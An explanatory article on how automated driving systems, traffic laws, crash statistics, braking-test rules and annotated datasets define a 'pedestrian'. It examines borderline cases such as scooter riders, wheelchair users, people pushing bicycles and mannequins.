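# Borderline road users and the definition of a pedestrian in automated driving

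## What a driving system does with the label "pedestrian"

In ordinary speech, a pedestrian is a person on foot. In an automated driving system (the sensors and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged), "pedestrian" is also a label, one of a short, fixed list of categories for objects on the road. The label fits most people on most streets, but it fits badly for someone on an electric scooter, in a wheelchair, pushing a bicycle or dressed as a bear. It also fits badly for a shop mannequin, a photograph of a person on the side of a bus, or a police officer waving traffic through a junction. Engineers, the annotators who label training images and the testers who check the finished product all need to classify these cases in the same way.

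The engineering body SAE International includes "object and event detection, recognition, classification, and response preparation" in its standard list of the tasks that make up driving. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) quotes the list in full. The paper singles out encounters with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, cyclists and scooter riders, who have no vehicle body to protect them, because a collision is more likely to injure them than someone inside a car.

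### One person at a kerb

When an automated car approaches a person standing at a kerb beside a crosswalk, many systems use a chain of separate programs to detect her, track her, predict where she will go and plan the car's response. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) arranges the research on camera-based protection of vulnerable road users in much the same order. Other systems train detection, tracking and prediction as a single network, and *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) points out that the effect of the class is harder to isolate in these systems. Most of the settings below come from Autoware, an open-source driving system whose developers publish its default values, and other systems will use different values.

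A driving system first senses its surroundings, without using the label "pedestrian". A camera records colour and texture. Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, returns a cloud of points.

A detector then picks out the patch of image or the cluster of points that belongs to the person, draws a box around it and attaches a class. It classifies by appearance (shape, size and texture), which is usually enough. In *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025), a classifier running on roadside lidar correctly identified 47 of 48 road users. The one error was a cyclist riding straight at the sensor, because a bicycle seen head-on is about as wide as a person. Cameras have a similar weakness. *The IMPTC Dataset* (Hetzel, Reichert and colleagues, 2023), recorded at a junction in Aschaffenburg, Germany, reports that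 the detection rate for bicycles differed by about 65 percentage points between frontal and side views.

Tracking links detections over time. It gives each person a stable identity and a speed, and it continues through short gaps when a van hides the person or the detector fails. The label starts to matter at this stage because the tracker needs a model of how the person can move. Hetzel and colleagues gave pedestrians a model that allows abrupt turns and rapid changes of speed. They gave cyclists, e-scooter riders and wheelchair users models built on arcs and straight lines, each with its own typical speed and acceleration.

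The label also determines which detections the tracker may join together. By default, Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* lets a detection labelled "pedestrian" continue only the track of a pedestrian, bicycle or motorcycle. If the label changes to "car" or "unknown", the new detection cannot extend the old track, and the object's history is not carried forward. In the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the car's driving system kept changing the victim's label in the seconds before impact. For objects labelled "unknown", Autoware's tracker estimates speed but, by default, does not pass it on.

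Running several models at once reduces the problem. Autoware runs pedestrian and bicycle models together, so a track can switch between them. Hetzel and colleagues also ran several models at once. When they let detections of people support the tracks of cyclists, their tracking accuracy for cyclists rose from 32.5% to 97.6%. This score falls with every miss, false detection and swapped identity.

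Next the system forecasts her path, which requires an assumption about where she wants to go. In an earlier build of Autoware's *map_based_prediction*, the label is a required input. If a pedestrian or cyclist moves toward a crosswalk or stops near one, the program adds a path to the far side, on the assumption that they intend to cross. It predicts a straight line for a pedestrian anywhere else, and a path that follows the road for a car, bus or truck.

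In *Road User Specific Trajectory Prediction in Mixed Traffic Using Map Data*, Boekema, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) used recordings from the centre of Delft to study a model that gives each class of road user its own map. Vehicles can follow lanes only in the legal direction, and cyclists can follow them either way. A pedestrian's map is a star of possible directions centred on the pedestrian, with arms based on average walking speed. Separate models for each class, together with extra training on automatically labelled paths, cut prediction error by up to 22.2% for pedestrians, 20.0% for cyclists and 18.2% for vehicles. Some of that gain came from the extra training. Systems that predict well rely on the class label, so a wrong label has worse consequences.

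In one street scene, Ivanovic and colleagues overwrote the input to a working prediction model so that every object, including the cars, was labeled a pedestrian with complete certainty. The forecast for the real pedestrian barely changed, but the forecasts for the cars dropped to normal walking speed, even though the model also had the cars' recent motion as input. This is a single illustrated scene, but it suggests that if a detector labels a scooter rider a pedestrian, the model could predict a position well short of where she will be.

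### Who goes first, and how much room

The planner uses the outputs of the earlier stages to decide how to steer and brake. At a crosswalk, it must also decide who goes first. Autoware's *Crosswalk* has an on-off switch for each of four classes (pedestrian, bicycle, motorcycle and unknown), and the car yields only to classes whose switch is on. For those classes, it compares how long the car and the person would each take to reach the point where their paths cross. In the developers' example settings, the car proceeds without planning a stop if it would arrive more than 4 seconds before the person, or if the person would arrive more than 13 seconds before the car. Otherwise, it stops. For example, it stops if the car is 6 seconds away and our pedestrian is 3 seconds away. Both times depend on estimated speeds, so an earlier tracking error can lead to a wrong decision about who goes first.

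The car would wait indefinitely for a person who stands at the kerb and never crosses, so the developers added a timeout after which the car drives on.

Away from crosswalks, the label determines the minimum side gap the car leaves when it steers around a stopped object. In Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects*, that gap is 0.5 metres for a pedestrian, 0.3 for a bicycle and minus 0.2 for "unknown". The negative figure means that the planned path may overlap the box around the object by 20 centimetres, although that box includes a small buffer. Where there is room, the car adds up to 0.7 metres for any of these classes. Before the car moves out, the module also checks for possible collisions with surrounding objects, but by default it excludes "unknown" ones. Within 2 metres of a crosswalk, the car does not steer around pedestrians or cyclists, since it ought to stop for them.

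A separate module can still stop an Autoware car for an obstacle in its path, even one the car has not identified. That module's behaviour also depends on the object's type, with a separate side margin for unknown objects, according to ROS Index's *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module*.

One line of configuration can change how a driving system treats everyone the annotators have put in the "pedestrian" class. Autoware's tuning guide for a university campus with many people on foot shows users how to switch off steering around pedestrians by changing a single "true" to "false".

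### A fixed list of labels

A class scheme is the fixed list of labels that a detector may give, ideally with a written rule for each. Autoware's has eight: car, truck, bus, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian and unknown. A typical classifier gives each object one score per class, and the scores must add up to one. A person walking beside a bicycle might score 0.55 for pedestrian, 0.40 for bicycle and 0.05 for motorcycle. These scores cannot represent an object that belongs partly to two classes or to none of them. Even when the object is strange, the scores add up to one and some class has the highest score.

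Ivanovic and colleagues observed that prediction programs usually receive only the most likely class and treat it as certain, so an object with a 0.55 probability of being a pedestrian becomes simply "pedestrian". In a large set of recordings from the ride-hailing company Lyft, they found that 2.1% of all tracked objects changed class while under observation. Most of those switches were between "unknown" and a named class, but about 14,500 objects switched from one named class to another. A majority vote over half a second corrected only 1–3% of the switches, so most were not brief flickers. The class probabilities were also of little use in spotting them, since the leading class had over 90% of the probability on average.

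A classifier can pass the probability of every class to the motion predictor, instead of only the most likely class. Ivanovic and colleagues built a predictor that uses these probabilities and tested it on recordings from Tokyo, where the classifier's outputs were less certain. The average prediction error over three seconds fell from 0.69 to 0.65 metres. The improvement was modest, and the method does not determine what the classes should be.

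Classifying an odd case as "unknown" has its own consequences, which can be bad for a person. The system may assign the person no speed, leave them less room, and skip the collision check before the car swings out. Other software drops such objects altogether. For example, one of the learned path predictors in Autoware publishes forecasts only for objects whose label is on a configured list.

People write these lists, and the lists differ. Zhang and colleagues note that the various kinds of vulnerable road user still have no clear, standard definitions. The scheme they adopt, from a 2024 US Department of Transportation competition, has separate classes for wheelchair users and for people on scooters and skateboards. It also puts people carrying umbrellas or luggage in a different class from "pedestrian", together with people who use canes or push strollers.

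### Counting the errors

Training and scoring a detector both require ground truth, the boxes and labels that human annotators have added to recorded data as the right answers. Hired annotators labelled eight classes of object in KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings, but KITTI's *Object Tracking Evaluation (2D bounding-boxes)* scores only cars and pedestrians because the other classes had too few examples.

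A miss is a real person the detector did not report. A false detection is a reported person who isn't there. Autoware's developers mention trees and poles being detected as pedestrians, which can make the car stop suddenly at a crosswalk. Misses lower recall, the share of real people that the detector found, and false detections lower precision, the share of its reports that were right.

Suppose that the ground truth contains 100 pedestrians. The detector finds 90 of them and also makes 10 false detections.

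- Recall = 90 found ÷ 100 real = 90%, with 10 misses.
- Precision = 90 correct ÷ 100 reported = 90%.

Suppose that all 10 false detections were people on e-scooters, whom the annotators had not counted as pedestrians. If the rule changes so that they do count, the ground truth grows to 110 pedestrians, of whom the detector found 100. With the same detector, precision rises to 100% and recall rises slightly, to about 91%.

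Changing the definition can also hide failures. Suppose the 10 missed people all use wheelchairs, and a new rule excludes wheelchair users from the class. Recall becomes 90 out of 90, though the detector still misses the same 10 people. Datasets can also mark ignore regions, which are image areas where detecting a person doesn't affect the score. A recall figure for pedestrians therefore means little unless readers know whom the annotators counted.

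### Why some cases are borderline

The word "pedestrian" implies several properties that nearly always occur together. A pedestrian is a living human on foot who moves at walking pace and can turn at once. Pedestrians have no protective shell, so drivers owe them care, and they have no authority to direct drivers. When these properties coincide, nobody needs to ask which of them the label stands for. The question arises in contested cases, each of which lacks at least one of the properties or adds something else.

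| Case | Living human | On foot | Walking pace, turns at once | Unprotected, owed care | Authority over traffic | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walker | yes | yes | yes | yes | none | nothing |
| Person pushing a bicycle | yes | yes | slower to turn | yes | none | outline includes a bicycle |
| E-scooter rider | yes | no | no, faster | yes | none | stands upright like a walker |
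| Wheelchair user | yes | no | partly | yes | none | low, seated outline |
| Person in costume | yes | yes | usually | yes | none | may not look human |
| Mannequin or statue | no | no | no | no | none | solid, human shape |
| Picture or reflection | no | no | no | no | none | human image, no body at that spot |
| Officer directing traffic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | gestures that drivers must obey |

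The detector identifies pedestrians by their appearance, which is the only property of a pedestrian that the person in costume lacks and the only one that the mannequin has.

The steps in the chain use different columns of this table. Path prediction depends on how a road user moves, the side gap should depend on how badly a collision would hurt them, and yielding depends partly on the law. An e-scooter rider should be grouped with pedestrians when the car chooses how much room to leave, but not when it predicts where she will be in three seconds. A system that passes on only one label per object treats her the same way in both steps. So for every row of the table, someone has to decide which property should determine the label, and for what purpose.

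## How traffic law, crash records and vehicle test rules define a pedestrian

Legislators dealt with these borderline cases long before engineers did, but there are several official definitions of a pedestrian. Traffic codes, crash statistics and vehicle tests serve different purposes, and a wheelchair user can be a pedestrian under one and not under another in the same town. A perception requirement (the written, checkable statement of what the system must detect) that covers whoever the traffic code calls a pedestrian therefore uses only one of these definitions.

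### Traffic codes

Many national traffic codes, especially in Europe, are based on the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), agreed in Vienna. Its first article defines many terms but not "pedestrian". It covers vehicles in more detail. Under the official text, published by the United Nations, countries may treat mopeds as cycles or, if they make a declaration, as motor cycles. A "power-driven vehicle" is any self-propelled road vehicle, with a few exceptions. Read literally, this definition includes e-scooters, which nobody had in mind in 1968.

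A European agreement that supplements the convention contains the missing clause about people (United Nations, 1979). People count as pedestrians while they push or pull a pram, a wheelchair or another small vehicle without an engine, or push a cycle or moped. Disabled people in wheelchairs also count if they propel the chair themselves or travel at walking pace. The clause does not cover people riding skateboards. The walking-pace test would suit engineers because a car's sensors can measure it.

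The United States leaves traffic law to the states, and the Uniform Vehicle Code is a model for them to copy. Its publisher suspended operations in 2008. NCUTCD (2021), a national committee on traffic signs and signals, proposed taking over the last edition, from 2000, with its wording unchanged. The code defines a pedestrian as "any person afoot", which includes a cyclist who has dismounted but, read literally, excludes a wheelchair user. Its definition of a "vehicle" covers almost any device that can carry a person on a highway, including wheelchairs and skateboards. The code exempts a motorised wheelchair from the rules for motor vehicles if the chair cannot exceed 8 mph and its user has a disability, but this exemption does not make the user a pedestrian. An e-scooter is a motor vehicle under the code and arguably a moped.

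Some states have expanded the definition of a pedestrian, with Michigan's addition based on the person's disability and Kansas's based mostly on the design of the device. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Vehicle Code* (1949) keeps "any person afoot" and, since 2019, adds anyone with a mobility disability who is using a power-driven mobility device. The Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Act Regulating Traffic; Definitions* (2021) adds anyone in a wheelchair, powered or not, and anyone using another low-powered vehicle designed specifically for disabled people. It also adds users of an "electric personal assistive mobility device", the statutory name for a self-balancing machine like the Segway.

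Section 467 of the *California Code, Vehicle Code*, reproduced by FindLaw, defines pedestrians as people on foot, on self-balancing devices, or using any human-powered conveyance except a bicycle. This includes skateboarders, roller skaters, riders of kick scooters and people who push their own wheelchairs. Users of powered wheelchairs are pedestrians only if a physical disability prevents them from getting about in one of those other ways. Riders of ordinary stand-up e-scooters are not pedestrians.

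Germany's road traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung*, mostly specify which rules apply to each road user rather than define who is a pedestrian. Section 24 excludes unpowered wheelchairs, prams, kick scooters, skates and similar devices from the category of vehicles and applies the rules for people on foot to their users. Powered wheelchairs may go wherever people may walk, but only at walking pace. Drivers must let both wheelchair users and people on foot cross at zebra crossings. Someone wheeling a bicycle is classed as a pedestrian with a vehicle. A separate 2019 regulation treats e-scooters as motor vehicles.

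| Text | Wheelchair user | Skateboarder | E-scooter rider | Person pushing a bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European agreement supplementing the Vienna Convention | pedestrian if self-propelled or at walking pace | not covered | not covered | pedestrian |
| Uniform Vehicle Code, definitions only | not a pedestrian | not a pedestrian | not a pedestrian | pedestrian |
| California, section 467 | pedestrian if the chair is human-powered; otherwise depends on disability | pedestrian | not a pedestrian | pedestrian |
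| Germany | pedestrian rules if unpowered; powered chairs share footways and crossing priority | pedestrian rules | not a pedestrian | pedestrian |

Only the person pushing a bicycle has the same classification in all the texts. This is a slight problem for automated driving, because that person's outline is hard for a detector to recognize.

### Crash records

The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), the US federal census of fatal road crashes, uses "pedestrian" only for people on foot. It has a separate category, which none of these codes contains, for people on "personal conveyances". These include wheelchairs, mobility scooters, skateboards, roller skates, kick scooters and self-balancing devices, with or without a motor. Bicycles are excluded because their riders pedal. A skateboarder killed on a Californian crosswalk would therefore be a pedestrian under state law but would be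 recorded in FARS as a person on a personal conveyance.

Regulators use the counts in these categories to decide what to regulate. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes US vehicle safety standards, cited the 6,272 pedestrian deaths recorded in 2019 to justify its rule on automatic emergency braking. If that figure covers only the record system's pedestrian category, it leaves out the wheelchair users and scooter riders who died on the road that year.

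Crash categories can also depend on circumstances that don't matter to the person in front of the car. In the same rulemaking, NHTSA discussed "frontovers", in which a vehicle moving slowly forward hits someone in the blind zone ahead of it. The agency has not settled on a definition. A crash in which a driver pulls out of a garage and hits a child would count, but typically not one in which a driver turns into a driveway and hits a child playing there. Researchers may have good reasons to separate these crashes, but a braking system needs to stop for the child in either case.

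### What the vehicle tests cover

NHTSA finalised the US braking rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), in 2024. It covers new light vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, including automated ones. The robotaxi company Zoox asked for an exemption, arguing that the agency had written the standard with human drivers in mind, but NHTSA refused.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* defines such a system broadly, as one that detects an imminent collision with "vehicles, objects, and road users". Porsche and Volkswagen objected that the tests involved only pedestrians and lead vehicles (the vehicle ahead in the same lane), and they asked the agency to replace "road users" with "pedestrian". NHTSA kept its wording but explained that the broader terms create no duty beyond the standard's specific requirements, which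 require a response only to lead vehicles and pedestrians.

In practice, the standard defines a pedestrian by its test mannequins, which represent an average-sized man and a child of six or seven, both on foot. The mannequins cross the road, walk along it or stand in it, and the car has to avoid touching them. Testers run some scenarios in both daylight and darkness.

Campaigners for disabled people asked for mannequins with wheelchairs, walkers, mobility scooters and canes. NHTSA replied that these need more development, research and testing, and that it might add them later. It also said it needed more research before it could propose requirements covering other road users. A standard cyclist dummy already existed, so the lack of one was not the obstacle to covering cyclists. NHTSA included the dummy's international specification in the rule, but only to use its range of skin colours for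 the pedestrian mannequins. Streetsblog USA's *Four Things to Know About the Historic Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2024) lists the people left out: those on bikes, scooters and motorcycles, and those who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes.

Cars may brake for these people even though no test covers them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, told NHTSA that the evidence did not show that current systems were tuned only to the adult male mannequin. This is mildly reassuring about short women and tall teenagers, but it is much weaker evidence about someone seated in a powered chair, whose outline and movement are both different. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, argued to NHTSA that without a test or an explicit statement, any ability to handle cyclists and other untested hazards is only presumed.

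Manufacturers do not have to comply with FMVSS 127 yet, and the compliance date may be postponed. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would take effect. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA announced a proposal to move the main compliance date from September 1, 2029, to September 1, 2031. The proposal has a 60-day comment period, although the headline of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the extension sound final. As of early December 2026, the compliance date is still September 1, 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers.

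NHTSA justifies the delay by saying that model year 2025 cars still do not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement also covers test speed tolerances and checks that a system can detect its own malfunctions. It proposes no new kind of road user for the tests. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and found it especially odd from a department that is fast-tracking autonomous vehicles, since those also rely on automatic braking.

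The EU's General Safety Regulation, 2019/2144, uses a broader term, "vulnerable road user", which it defines as a non-motorised road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, or a user of a powered two-wheeler. A powered wheelchair has a motor and more than two wheels, so read literally, the definition excludes its user, though the drafters almost certainly did not intend this. An e-scooter rider qualifies only if the scooter counts as a powered two-wheeler. The regulation's braking requirement is narrower than its definition. The system must detect pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles and obstacles, but the requirement does not name motorcyclists. It has applied to all new cars since July 2026.

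Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for car buyers, has no legal power but tests cars against a wider range of road users. Its current crash-avoidance protocols, in use since the start of 2026, cover adult and child pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

That still leaves most of the contested users without a standard test target in any of these programmes:

- wheelchair users, and people with walkers or canes
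- riders of stand-up e-scooters and skateboards
- people pushing bicycles or prams
- people in costume
- officers directing traffic, as distinct from ordinary adults standing in the road

The US standard also doesn't test whether a car brakes needlessly for things that merely look like people, such as a poster, a reflection or a shop mannequin. In one of its two tests for needless braking, the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other it passes between two stationary vehicles. NHTSA concedes that these tests are "by no means comprehensive".

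### Borrowing the legal definition

There is a serious argument for using the traffic code's definition of a pedestrian in a perception requirement, because an automated vehicle must obey the code, and the code grants right of way by category. In California, as Plaintiff Magazine's *Hey, you're riding in the crosswalk* explains, a driver approaching a crosswalk must yield to pedestrians but need not yield to someone cycling across it. If the cyclist gets off and walks, the driver must yield. A car that cannot tell a cyclist from someone walking a bicycle cannot apply the rule as written, and can at best yield to both.

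Some legal categories depend on facts that a vehicle's sensors cannot detect or may miss. In California, a person crossing the street in a powered wheelchair is a pedestrian if they cannot walk, but not if they can walk and have borrowed the chair. If the chairs are identical, no camera or lidar can tell the two people apart. Kick scooters and electric scooters raise a similar problem, because the rider's legal status depends on whether the scooter has a motor, which may be hard to see from 40 metres away.

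According to Plaintiff Magazine, a tricyclist may or may not have the right of way in a crosswalk. Under section 231 of the California Vehicle Code (also on FindLaw), a bicycle may have any number of wheels, but its rider must propel it through a belt, chain or gears. An adult's chain-driven tricycle is therefore a bicycle, while a toddler whose tricycle has pedals fixed to the front wheel is a pedestrian. The result is reasonable, but a perception system should not have to detect a chain to tell the two riders apart.

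Courts can use definitions like these because they work slowly and after the event, with witnesses and medical records. In *Jermane v. Forfar* (Justia), a Californian appeal court had to decide after a crash whether a man on a human-powered scooter had been a pedestrian. It reasoned partly by elimination. His scooter was not legally a vehicle, so unless he was a pedestrian, the traffic rules gave him no rights or duties. That is a reasonable way to settle what duties people owed each other, but it does not address how fast a scooter travels or how sharply it can turn, which was the information the car needed at the time.

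The legal definition can still work when it depends on facts a vehicle can't observe, such as whether someone has a disability. Human drivers can't see a disability either, but they yield to everyone in a wheelchair and lose only a few seconds if they are wrong. An automated vehicle can do the same by acting on what is visible and yielding when in doubt. Some laws already make this easy, such as Kansas law, which covers everyone in a wheelchair, whatever their reason for using it. Germany's crossing rule protects people who recognisably want to cross, so the duty depends on what a driver can perceive.

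California's legal definition of a pedestrian includes skateboarders as well as walkers so that both have the same rights, but they move quite differently. Automated cars use the label to predict a road user's path, so a detector trained on this definition could lead a car to expect a skateboarder coming downhill at 25 km/h to move at walking pace.

The legal definition of a pedestrian also varies by state. Someone on a Segway is a pedestrian under the Kansas definition but not under Michigan's, although the machine looks and moves the same in both states. If a detector's classes followed the law, annotators would have to label the same image differently for each state, and engineers would need a separate detector for each set of labels.

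The legal definition belongs in the rule for yielding, not in the detector's list of classes. The detector can report physical facts, such as that a person is seated, on wheels and moving at 6 km/h. A separate rule for each jurisdiction can then determine who has the right of way. Autoware's separate yielding switches for pedestrians and bicycles are a start, but it has no switch for wheelchair users because its classes do not distinguish them.

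## How driving datasets label the contested cases

If the legal definition stays out of the detector, the detector's working definition of a pedestrian comes in practice from the annotators. Developers train the detector on thousands of street images in which annotators have marked the people, adjusting the network until its output matches the marks. If annotators are instructed to label scooter riders as pedestrians, the detector will tend to label them that way too.

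Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, corrupted their own labels to test how much labelling errors affect a detector. They ran a detector at an early stage of training over their images, collected 11,000 of its highest-confidence false detections of people, and labelled these as pedestrians. That added about one false pedestrian for every ten real ones. A second detector, trained on the corrupted labels, had a miss rate of 12.7%, against 9.4% with the original labels. (This miss rate is an average over settings that allow between one false detection per 100 images and one per image.) When they instead added twice as many false boxes at random places, the miss rate did not change. Unlike the random boxes, the pedestrian look-alikes had a common appearance that a network could learn, as mannequins and scooter riders do.

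### Legs or a device

Cityscapes is a good place to compare instructions, because three groups have labelled the same images under different rules. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, recorded streets in 50 cities, mostly in Germany, and outlined the objects in 5,000 images in fine detail. They divided people into two classes by how they get about:

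- A "person" is any of "all humans that would primarily rely on their legs to move if necessary".
- A "rider" is any of the "humans relying on some device for movement".

The person class includes someone sitting on a bench, since she would get up and walk. It also includes someone pushing a bicycle or standing beside one "with both legs on the same side of the bicycle". This implies that a cyclist waiting at a red light with a foot on either side is still a rider. The rider class also includes people on scooters, skateboards, skates, Segways and horses, people in wheelchairs, and the drivers of convertibles and road-cleaning vehicles.

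The criterion is more useful than the list of examples. "Scooter" probably meant a motor scooter in 2016, since the word appears beside motorcycles and mopeds elsewhere in the class table. But an e-scooter rider also relies on a device, so an annotator can classify her without a new rule. The criterion works less well for babies. Cordts and colleagues count them as persons, although a baby cannot rely on its legs and a baby in a pram relies on a device.

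A rider class this broad includes both a wheelchair user at 5 km/h and a motorcyclist at 50 km/h, so the label gives a car little information beyond the fact that the person will not move like someone on foot.

*InfraParis* (Franchi, Hariat and colleagues, 2023) applies nearly the same rules to 7,301 images from in and around Paris. It labels people on scooters, skateboards and rollerblades and people in wheelchairs as riders, and people pushing bicycles as persons. A backpack is labelled as part of the person, but a trolley that touches the ground is not.

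InfraParis provides outlines for both classes but object-detection boxes only for "person". Wheelchair users fall in the other class, so they have outlines but no boxes. Unless developers correct for this, a detector trained on the boxes will treat wheelchair users as background.

The published figures make it hard to judge how consistently annotators label these cases. When Cordts and colleagues had different annotators label the same 30 images, the two sets of labels agreed on 96% of pixels. This suggests that annotators label roads and buildings consistently. In InfraParis, however, persons fill 0.16% of the pixels and riders 0.03%, so two annotators could disagree about every wheelchair user and still agree on more than 99% of the pixels.

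Telling persons from riders was also hard for the networks of the time. Cordts and colleagues gave one network the correct outline of every object, so that it only had to choose the class. It scored 90.6% for persons and 69.2% for riders. This score is the number of pixels the network correctly assigned to a class, divided by the number that either belong to the class or were assigned to it. They also report scores for broader classes, called superclasses. Persons and riders both belong to the superclass "human", so confusing them does not lower that score.

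### Posture

Annotators for *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) sorted each person outlined in Cityscapes into one of four classes by posture. A pedestrian is walking, running or standing up. A rider is on a bicycle or motorbike. The other two classes are "sitting person" and "other person", the latter for unusual postures such as stretching. Of about 35,000 people, 83% were pedestrians, 10% riders and 5% sitting.

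Someone pushing a bicycle is walking and therefore counts as a pedestrian. The published rules do not make clear how to label the other two contested road users. An e-scooter rider is standing, but on a vehicle that is neither a bicycle nor a motorbike. A wheelchair user is sitting, but was already labelled "rider" in Cityscapes.

The choice matters because the pedestrian score disregards riders, sitting people and people in other postures.

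Grouping people by posture suits the way the annotators drew their boxes. For pedestrians and riders, they drew a line from the top of the head to a point between the feet, and software turned it into a box 0.41 times as wide as it was tall. No standard shape fits seated people, so the annotators drew a box around only the visible part of them. This is a sensible way to get well-aligned boxes, but it has little to do with how a car should treat the people in them.

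### Attributes

The third set of Cityscapes labels comes from Metwaly, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *CAR*, short for Cityscapes Attributes Recognition. They undid the division between legs and devices. Cityscapes has 17,994 single persons and 1,807 single riders in the images they counted, plus 938 groups, and they put all 20,739 into one class called "Pedestrian". They then recorded the differences as attributes, which are properties noted in addition to the class:

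- how much of the person is visible, in steps of 20%
- adult or child
- police officer, construction worker or neither
- sitting, lying down, standing, walking, running or riding
- whether the person is using a vehicle, which can be a bicycle, motorcycle, scooter, wheelchair or something else
- whether the person is pushing or dragging something
- whether the person is carrying anything, such as a child or a backpack
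- whether the person may be unable to hear, is blind, or has another disability (three separate attributes)

A person pushing a bicycle is labelled as a pedestrian who is walking and pushing something, and an e-scooter rider as a pedestrian who is riding and using a vehicle. These labels are much closer to what the later stages of a driving system need.

The dataset by Metwaly and colleagues leaves some decisions to the annotator. A wheelchair user is both sitting and, arguably, riding, but the activity attribute allows only one answer. The "using a vehicle" attribute is yes or no, so it does not distinguish a wheelchair from a motorcycle. The hearing attribute records things like headphones, since annotators cannot see deafness, and they probably often have to guess at blindness. Metwaly and colleagues let annotators answer "unclear" to any question. They also had five people label each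 object and gave more weight to those who did well on hidden test questions.

The main drawback of attributes is that they require many examples. If "unclear" counts as an answer, this scheme allows 367,416 combinations of attributes for a pedestrian. Metwaly and colleagues had annotated 2,445 pedestrians, so more than 99% of the combinations have no example. A network can learn each attribute separately, which helps, but its training data may not include a child in a wheelchair.

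A dataset can also attach attributes to the vehicle. Metwaly and colleagues list "has rider" among the attributes for bicycles, motorcycles and portable vehicles in nuScenes, another driving dataset.

### Separate boxes for the rider and the vehicle

EuroCity Persons contains images from 31 European cities. Its annotators drew one box around each rider and another around what the rider was using, then labelled the second box as a bicycle, buggy, motorbike, scooter, tricycle or wheelchair. These labels distinguish wheelchair users from motorcyclists, which the Cityscapes rider class does not. The list is closed, however, and has no entry for skateboards. The scheme also counts a child in a buggy as a rider.

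Because riders were labelled separately, Braun and colleagues could test whether training on them improves a detector. They counted every rider reported as a pedestrian as an error. A detector trained only on pedestrians had a miss rate of 11.0%. Adding riders as a second class lowered the miss rate for pedestrians to 10.3%. This modest gain suggests that a narrow pedestrian class works better when the detector has another class for the people left out of it.

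### Human likenesses and ignore regions

Posters, mannequins and reflections need a different kind of rule, because there is no person to classify. Neither the Cityscapes class table nor CAR's list of pedestrian attributes includes such a rule. A poster on a permanent advertising sign would probably fall under a Cityscapes label for miscellaneous fixed objects, which is excluded from training and scoring.

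Datasets usually mark these cases as ignore regions, where detecting a person does not affect the score. For CityPersons, annotators searched each whole image for people on posters, statues, mannequins and reflections in mirrors or windows, and marked them all as ignore regions. *WiderPerson* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) used much the same list, although its 13,382 images came from web searches rather than from a camera on a car.

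*MOTChallenge* (Dendorfer, Ošep and colleagues, 2020) describes a benchmark that applies the idea more widely, to tracking people in video of streets and indoor spaces. Its targets are upright people, including cyclists and skaters. Mannequins, pictures, reflections, people behind glass, and people who are sitting or lying down are "distractors", and tracking them or ignoring them does not affect a tracker's score. The rule for cyclists is not entirely clear, because the benchmark's count of bounding boxes lists "person on vehicle" separately from "pedestrian".

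A typical detector trains on patches of each image. Patches that overlap a labelled person raise its scores for similar patches, and patches from elsewhere lower them. Developers stop the training program from taking background patches from ignore regions, so a mannequin in one of these regions neither raises nor lowers the scores.

Special handling of ignore regions in training works better than treating them as background. When Braun and colleagues trained without it, the miss rate rose from 9.4% to 10.9%. In an earlier experiment on a different dataset, Zhang and colleagues lowered their miss rate by 1.33 percentage points by adding it. The ignore regions in both experiments covered doubtful cases and crowds in which nobody could separate the individuals. The EuroCity regions also covered people too small to box, but neither result is about mannequins.

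A detector trained this way has still learned from other examples to report things shaped like people, so it will probably report many mannequins. The test score won't reveal this, because the test ignores the same regions. If one detector reports every mannequin on a shopping street and another reports none, their scores can be identical, even though a car using the first might brake outside every clothes shop. An ignore region is a reasonable label for a blurred figure in a crowd, where the annotator is in doubt, but it discards useful information when the annotator knows that the figure is a mannequin.

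EuroCity Persons gives flat images of people, including reflections and depictions such as large posters, their own class. Braun and colleagues count a pedestrian detected there as a false detection because of the detector's purpose, and they found that these images were among its main sources of error. They add that anyone who prefers a more lenient score can easily exclude them. If a dataset instead marks such images as ignore regions without recording why, users cannot later pick them out to count detections there as errors.

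The table compares the rules. "Unclear" means that the published rules do not place the case. InfraParis shares a column with Cityscapes.

| Case | Cityscapes, InfraParis | CAR | CityPersons | WiderPerson | EuroCity Persons | MOTChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scooter rider | rider | pedestrian using a vehicle | unclear | unclear | rider, plus a box for the scooter | target |
| Wheelchair user | rider | pedestrian using a vehicle | unclear | unclear | rider, plus a box for the wheelchair | distractor, because seated |
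| Person pushing a bicycle | person | pedestrian pushing something | pedestrian | pedestrian, by implication | pedestrian, by implication | target |
| Mannequin | unclear | unclear | ignore region | ignore region | unclear | distractor |
| Poster of a person | unclear | unclear | ignore region | ignore region | separate class | distractor |
| Reflection of a person | unclear | unclear | ignore region | ignore region | separate class | distractor |

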